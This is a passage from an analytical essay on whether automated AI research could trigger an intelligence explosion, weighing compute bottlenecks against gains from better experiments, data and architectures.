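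Forethought argues that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely if future methods resemble past ones, because progress with fixed compute would be slower than the historical rate. But it could make an explosion more likely if each level of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile. Researchers with 10^32 FLOP for a training run might find many improvements that are useless at 10^27 FLOP. A method with a larger advantage would also be easier to recognise in experiments.

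The case for slower progress is better supported because it rests on measured differences between architectures, whereas nobody has evidence about how many methods would become useful at 10^32 FLOP. The possibility that many would also matters more if the acceleration begins after companies have built much more hardware than if it begins on today's chips.

### Answers to the compute objection

One answer is that AI could choose better experiments. In the formula with σ at 0.5, getting twice as much useful information from each experiment has the same effect as doubling E, which raises the ceiling on research effort from 2× to 4×. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of AI models with human experts suggests that such gains are possible, at least on problems with a clear score.

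A single improvement of this kind would only raise the ceiling. To sustain an acceleration, the value of each experiment would have to keep increasing. Better training methods could help by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If the number of useful experiments on a fixed stock of chips grew in proportion to A, labour and experiments would increase together, and the threshold for r would return to 1. The threshold would not return to 1 if each experiment had to get larger at the same rate, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier measure.

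Better data is another possible way around the limit. If Millidge is right that most past progress came from data, AI might speed up work on data without many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in initial training probably gives a one-time boost, but AI systems could help design a growing supply of problems and environments for reinforcement learning. This seems most promising in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For other work, people may still have to judge the results. Writing the data and testing whether it improves a model also take compute, so improving data would still require chips, though fewer.

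Researchers might also find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Finding it might not take much compute, since the experiments in the original transformer paper took little. But the agents tested so far have mostly tuned or combined known methods, and a new architecture might show its advantage only in runs too large for the agents to repeat often. Even a tenfold gain from such a discovery would be a one-time improvement unless the improved models helped researchers make the next discovery sooner.
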